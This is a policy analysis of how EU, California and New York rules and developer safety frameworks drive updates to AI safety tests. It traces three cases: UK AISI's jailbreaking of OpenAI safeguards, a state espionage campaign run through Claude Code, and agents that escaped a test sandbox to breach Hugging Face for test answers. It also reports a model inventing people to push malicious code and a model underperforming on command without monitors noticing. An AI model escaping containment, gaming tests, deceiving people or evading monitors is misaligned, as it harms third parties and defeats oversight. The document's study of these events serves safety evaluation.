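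The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) or 29 August according to *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq). One group of requests concerned safety, security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data.

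The EU's AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents in which their models broke into other organisations. It had found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission wanted more detail, including how the two companies had changed their risk assessments after the incidents. That is close to asking whether the incidents had changed their safety tests. The companies' answers aren't public.

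Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents, because they happened during testing. Four members of the European Parliament argue that current rules don't apply to testing. A Commission spokesman replied that the Act applies from testing onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face attack reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that OpenAI had to file a report.

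This dispute matters less for misuse cases because they mostly involve criminals using models already on the market, to which the Code's monitoring and reporting duties clearly apply.

Checking what developers claim is a bigger problem. The AI Office employs about 125 people, according to The New Indian Express. The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 200 to enforce the whole Act, half of them in the AI safety unit. Uuk describes a complaint, made in an open letter, that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations.

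The public sees even less than the Office. Developers publish summaries of their model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, which CSET criticises as a serious limit on outside scrutiny. The full report must include a log of what has changed and why. An official could use that log to check whether a developer changed its tests after a misuse case, but an outside researcher usually could not.

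### State laws in the United States

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers of advanced models to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. The framework must explain how they assess catastrophic risks, how they use outside testers and what leads them to update it.

A developer chooses what to promise in its framework but must then keep those promises. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that breaking them can bring a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The risk of a fine gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague. California could fine a developer that promised to build a test within 60 days of every serious misuse case and failed to do so, but a developer that promised only to "consider" new evidence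 would be much less likely to be fined.

SB 53 also defines "critical safety incidents", which developers must report to California's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage
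- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Developers have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

Very few misuse cases would meet this definition. The Cambodian romance scam wouldn't. The espionage campaign that got the maximum risk score in Anthropic's study probably wouldn't either, because it caused no known deaths or damage on that scale. If the hospital attackers had injured nobody and done $20 million of damage, their attacks would be a serious breach under the EU's Code but probably not a critical incident in California.

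When a report reaches the Office of Emergency Services, state officials can pass it to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. The public can't get it through a records request, and rival developers and outside testers have no right to see it. Starting in 2027, the Office will publish anonymized summaries once a year. The summaries could reveal a new kind of danger, but they will come too late and contain too little detail for most people who build safety tests.

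New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It broadly follows California's approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident to the state after determining that one has occurred. It also creates an oversight office within New York's Department of Financial Services. The shorter deadline will help officials respond to an emergency but will do little to improve testing, because developers seldom know within three days exactly what a model contributed to an incident.

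### What company policies promise

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, the commitment that matters most for catching a new kind of misuse.

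The scores measure companies' written promises in 2025. A company can do better or worse than its policy requires, and the scoring involves some personal judgement. But the policies' wording supports the basic criticism. Companies often write that they "may consider" an important step or will take it "as appropriate", so an outsider can't tell whether they have broken a promise. Some also measure their risk against competitors' models, which could let standards fall across the industry.

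The policies of the three leading developers give different reasons for testing again:

- Google DeepMind's, as mentioned earlier, depends on gains in a model's ability, so a new way of misusing an unchanged model wouldn't automatically count. In practice Google goes further, since it has used threat intelligence to design its cyber tests.
- OpenAI's bases elicitation on what attackers could manage, so if they develop better tools, its testers should too, much as under Appendix 3 of the EU's Code. This updates the conditions of a test but doesn't necessarily add a new one.
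- Anthropic's was the only one of the twelve to document in detail something like an executive in charge of risk. That gives someone the authority to order new tests, but doesn't oblige them to do it.

Microsoft's requirement for a check every six months is firmer than any of these because an outsider can tell whether the check happened on time. The requirement doesn't guarantee that the check will include recent misuse.

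The EU's Code now adds to these policies for the companies that have signed it. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reports that OpenAI has explained how its safety work matches the Code.

| Text | When must the developer look again? | Must it change its tests? | Who receives incident reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | After material changes in use, serious incidents, near misses or evidence that tests were misleading | Partly: tests must match attackers' methods and reflect known ways around safeguards | AI Office and national authorities |
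| California's SB 53 | At least once a year, for the framework | Only if its own framework promises this | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California | Similar to California | New York State |
| Company policies | Usually after gains in ability or at set intervals | Few firm promises | Depends on the law and on voluntary agreements |

### Should updating tests be a legal duty?

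The main argument for a binding duty to update tests is that developers have weak reasons to do so on their own. A new test costs money, and if the next model does worryingly well on it, the developer may have to delay a release while its rivals carry on. A duty that applied to every developer would remove much of that disadvantage. Regulators could also simply ask a developer what it changed after finding a case of misuse.

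Stelling and colleagues partly support this. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve companies would score 54%, three times the median. Companies could therefore promise far more than they do, and voluntary policies have not brought most of them close to that level.

Critics can reasonably argue that rigid rules would produce bad tests. If the law required a test for every misuse case, a developer that confirmed 200 cases a year and spent three weeks on each would need about 13 full-time specialists. Many of the cases would be nearly identical, and the developer would be tempted to write easy tests. Rules also become outdated quickly. The Code's drafters suggested reviewing it about every two years, but some cyber tests have become too easy for models within months.

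A more serious objection is that developers may avoid looking for misuse if every confirmed case creates work and legal risk. The Code's reporting deadlines start when a developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a developer that never investigates has less to report. The Code states that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but the worry about lawsuits described earlier would remain. A duty to update tests therefore needs a separate duty to monitor for misuse, and regulators should check the monitoring against tips from victims and outside researchers.

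The third objection is that a duty to update tests could spread dangerous information. To prove that it had updated a biological test, a developer might have to send officials the details of a case involving a pathogen, and those officials could leak them. This is a good argument against making developers hand over their tests, but a weak one against making them build the tests, since the details can stay inside the company.

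A narrow duty could avoid most of these problems. Once a developer has confirmed a severe case of misuse, or a large group of similar cases, it would have a fixed time either to add a test or to record why an existing test already covers the ability involved. Either way, it would have to show that the misused model scores high on the test, then run the test on the next model before release. The regulator would receive the dates and a general description, and could inspect the rest at the company's offices.

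The law could leave the test's design to testers, so they could keep improving it. The law would need to define "severe", and the threshold should be much lower than California's, because the developer will probably have released several more models by the time a misuse case has caused $1 billion in damage.

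## Three cases followed from discovery to later tests

Three cases from 2025 and 2026 show how long it can take for a discovery to lead to a test, and where public evidence is missing. A test that came after a discovery may be unrelated to it, so each link below counts as established only if somebody involved has stated it.

### The flaws that CAISI and UK AISI reported to OpenAI

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI launched on 17 July 2025, could browse the web and run programs on a user's behalf. CAISI had early access to it and later attacked the released product to look for weaknesses. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two previously unknown flaws. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer systems available to the agent and to impersonate the user on websites the user had logged into.

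CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to attackers because other protections stood in the way. (OpenAI attributes this misjudgement to CAISI, but CyberScoop attributes it to OpenAI's engineers.) CAISI then combined the flaws with a different kind of attack and succeeded about half the time. It reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Someone testing each flaw separately would probably have judged both harmless.

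From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, UK AISI tested prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Its staff attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the staff attacked again. They were looking for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on many different harmful requests. The two teams met about once a week, and the institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product, changed how it enforced its policies, and trained its classifiers further.

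This discovery clearly led to a test. OpenAI states that it improved its monitoring systems by measuring them against universal jailbreaks UK AISI had found. The work also covered GPT-5, which came out a month after ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's account gives no before-and-after scores, so outsiders can't tell how much the protections improved. According to OpenAI, the institute believes the protections became substantially stronger, and that anyone developing a new universal attack would probably set off enough alarms to get banned. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the collaboration but leaves the details to the companies.

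The exercise is weaker evidence about the danger from criminals. UK AISI could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models, and OpenAI had switched off its account-banning system during the tests. These conditions, which real attackers would not have had, made the search much faster.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) also describes a test of the model that monitors conversations about biology, which included jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. The new version caught about 84% of the dangerous examples, and about 65% of the examples it flagged were dangerous. OpenAI doesn't say whether any of the missed jailbreaks came from UK AISI. They could also have come from other testers. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* reports that 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety submitted 110 attacks before the launch, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's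 internal risk thresholds.

The flaws are harder to follow beyond GPT-5. OpenAI says in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it checked Astra against jailbreaks found in previous testing periods. These may well include the ones from 2025, but its summary doesn't identify them. OpenAI has described a repair for the two flaws CAISI found, but not a test that would show whether a later agent had similar weaknesses.

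### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. (This is the campaign that received the maximum risk score in Anthropic's later study of 832 accounts.)

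The attackers chose the targets and built the system that directed the model. They also approved the most important steps, such as the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the choice of which data to take. Between these decisions, the model studied the networks, found weaknesses, wrote attack code, moved from machine to machine and sorted the stolen data. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, the model worked for one to four hours, while the human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

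Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of requests. Sceptics have questioned this account, and there are good reasons to doubt the percentage. An automated system sends requests far faster than a person can type, so counting requests would exaggerate the model's share. A person's decision about whom to attack may also matter more than a thousand routine scans.

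The account is hard to check, too. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces that other companies could look for in their records, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers. The attackers relied mostly on freely available hacking tools, many of which already automate part of the work, so it isn't clear how much the model added. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that security teams should use more AI for defence.

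Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. The attackers had to check its results, which must have reduced the time they saved. Because Anthropic reported these failures, the rest of its account is more believable. The objections cast serious doubt on the 80–90% figure, but much less on the basic claim that a group used a commercial model to carry out most stages of real break-ins.

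In the ten days after detecting the campaign, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It told the public on 13 November, about two months after the discovery. By then it had improved its cyber classifiers and was developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It also said it had built the attack pattern into its wider safety controls and policies, but it did not name any pre-release test that it had added or changed.

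Outside testers ran comparable tasks on later Claude models. In spring 2026, UK AISI reported how Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview had performed on The Last Ones, its simulated company network. AISI doesn't present such networks as a response to the campaign, and the timing alone isn't evidence that the campaign prompted the tests.

OpenAI had already tested ChatGPT Agent on simulated attacks scored by milestones and published the results in July 2025, two months before Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 campaign. Testers therefore didn't need the campaign to think of such tests, but it did give them much better evidence that real attackers wanted this kind of help from AI.

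The tests on simulated networks also leave out an important part of the case, because a model attacks only one network with no human help, while GTG-1002 used a model to attack several organisations at once with a little human supervision. To test for that ability, testers could give a skilled operator 20 minutes to supervise a model's attacks on five simulated networks, then compare the result with what the same operator achieves in a full day without the model.

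### The Hugging Face breach of 2026

The Hugging Face breach was unauthorised action by AI models under test rather than misuse by people, but the tests that followed it are unusually well documented. In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, to measure the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model. OpenAI had switched off its usual cyber safeguards. Agents running on the two models got out of their closed environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to their test tasks.

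OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice the problem. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives the dates:

- On 12 May, an agent left a message for other agents in a shared software service. More agents followed, and the service became an unofficial message board.
- By 26 May, agents had found a way to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden access.
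- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that it was not necessary to stop it.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the shared service. Staff found that agents had taken control of it, repaired it and blocked the weaknesses they knew about.
- On 7 July, cyber tests resumed, and by the next day agents were back on the internet.

At the time of the July repair, the incident-response leaders did not know how important the agents' messages were. When Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's security tools raised another alert on 19 July. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

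OpenAI found the link about 55 days after forbidden internet access was first observed, and disclosed it one day later. OpenAI believes its new monitoring, which reads models' reasoning during tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after studying the incident, when it knew what to look for.

Two outside organisations, METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, also investigated and published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period includes the attack but leaves out May and June, when OpenAI missed or failed to act on warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*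 (2026). The public therefore has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of why nobody stopped the agents sooner.

The investigation produced a finding that other test-builders can use. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. These tasks made up only 22% of the test but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. The relative chance that a task came up for discussion was:

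(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was thus about 47 times as likely as other tasks to appear on the board. Agents also joined the board more often when OpenAI gave them more compute for reasoning. Developers use long runs and very hard tasks to find the limits of a model's abilities, so good elicitation can make this behaviour more likely.

### From the breach to a test of Astra

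After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary results available by 26 August, the rate with the instructions and supporting software from OpenAI's public coding product was less than 1% of the rate in the research set-up.

OpenAI then reported results for its next major model, Astra, in the system card of 3 September. The relevant test, a "honeypot", offers a model a tempting but forbidden way to solve its task. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol took the forbidden route in 48.2% of cases without its production safeguards, compared with 0.0% for Astra. The test appears to be the one from the August report, or a version of it.

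Of the three cases, this one can be traced most completely from discovery to later test, because OpenAI itself connects the test to the incident. OpenAI had a working evaluation within 37 days of finding the link to Hugging Face and had published a result for a later model within 45 days.

After the breach, OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and strengthened its alignment training, which teaches a model to stay within the limits its developer sets. If that training included situations like the honeypot, the zero may show only that Astra had learned to behave in familiar situations. On 9 September, OpenAI revised the card to clarify how the test related to Astra's training. It also warned that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

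Astra might also have recognised the test. OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its visible reasoning. When researchers told it to underperform, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. These findings make a perfect score on the honeypot harder to interpret, though they don't show that Astra hid anything there.

### UK AISI's runs and its later test

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, UK AISI discovered that agents in its own tests had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the tests as routine. They were meant to compare an existing simulated network with a new one, so they were not a response to the Hugging Face breach.

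The institute had run seven models 122 times in all, with their cyber classifiers off and internet access deliberately allowed. It found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real harm.

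Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs and Sol in 1 of its 35. These figures are a poor basis for comparing the two models because the runs were not independent. One agent left behind accounts and files, with instructions for using them, and later agents found and used them, so one failure could make others more likely.

The institute's own mistakes contributed. In some runs, badly configured instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. As OpenAI also points out, nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. But these mistakes don't fully explain the behavior, since agents sometimes acted this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

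The behaviour began on 25 July and went unnoticed for three days. The institute had no system for watching these runs live, so it learned of the behaviour from a general security alert. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The institute has since been adding live monitoring, tighter internet controls and checks that each task can be solved as intended.

On 28 September, AISI published a new, fully simulated evaluation of this kind of behaviour. In it, GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they trust, more often than earlier OpenAI models. The same month, The Next Web reported that a pre-release version of Astra, with its cyber classifiers off, completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

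The test closely resembles the worst of the July incidents, so that incident probably prompted it, although the institute doesn't say so in its short public summary. OpenAI probably had at least some of the findings before it released Astra. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that the system card describes independent tests with this behaviour, although the launch announcement leaves them out.

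OpenAI's honeypot and UK AISI's simulation thus point in opposite directions. On the first, Astra was far better behaved than Sol, and on the second it was worse. Part of the explanation could be Astra's greater skill, because a model has to attempt an attack and also succeed at it:

P(completed attack) = P(attempt) × P(success if attempted)

Suppose both models attempted the attack in 30% of runs. Sol would then have succeeded in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%, even though both attempted to break the rules equally often. Testers should therefore publish the number of attempts as well as completed attacks.

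Even so, an attempt rate of at least 29.2% in one setting and zero in another is hard to explain unless the settings matter a great deal. OpenAI's training seems to have fixed the behaviour that its own test measured, but not a closely related one. A developer that builds a test from an incident should therefore have an outside tester write a second test and keep its contents from the training team.

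### Comparing the delays

| Discovery | Time until the people who could act knew | Time until the public knew | Time until a result for a later model | Stated link between discovery and test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's flaws in ChatGPT Agent | Immediate, with a repair in one business day | Under 2 months | No test named | No |
| UK AISI's universal jailbreaks | Days, through roughly weekly meetings | 1–4 months | At most about 3 months (GPT-5), with no score | Yes for the monitoring systems, but not for models after GPT-5 |
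| The GTG-1002 campaign | About 10 days or less | 2 months | About half a year, if UK AISI's simulated network counts | No |
| The Hugging Face breach | Same day | 1 day | 45 days (Astra, 0.0%) | Yes |
| UK AISI's July runs | Minutes, with the runs stopped within an hour | At most 2 months | 62 days (Astra, 29.2%) | No, but likely |

The table counts delays from when someone recognised the problem, which makes OpenAI's response in the Hugging Face case look faster than it was. The result for Astra came 100 days after 26 May, when agents were already on the internet and a team had noticed. OpenAI spent more than half of that time working out what was happening, because different teams had different pieces of the evidence and staff treated the alerts as computer system faults instead of signs of how the models behaved. OpenAI's later review found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings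 during training, so OpenAI could have written a test for this in May. For GTG-1002, nobody has said publicly how long the campaign ran before Anthropic detected it.

Problems were fixed fastest when the people who found them already worked with the company that could fix them. CAISI and UK AISI didn't have to look for a reporting form or persuade a stranger to take them seriously. UK AISI also had access to prototypes, so OpenAI could change the safeguards before release and let the institute attack them again.

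OpenAI had other advantages in building the honeypot, and a developer rarely has all of them after an ordinary misuse case. It already had ExploitGym, including tasks that no model could solve, and full records of what the agents had done. The agents were its own, so it had no customer's privacy to protect. Astra was also nearly ready, which gave OpenAI a reason to finish the test and a model to run it on.

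With GTG-1002, Anthropic had to protect the victims, and it could see only the part of the attackers' operation that passed through Claude. To rebuild the case as a test, it would have needed to imitate several companies' networks and the people supervising the attack. Improving a classifier probably protected customers sooner. Anthropic may also have written a test and kept it secret.
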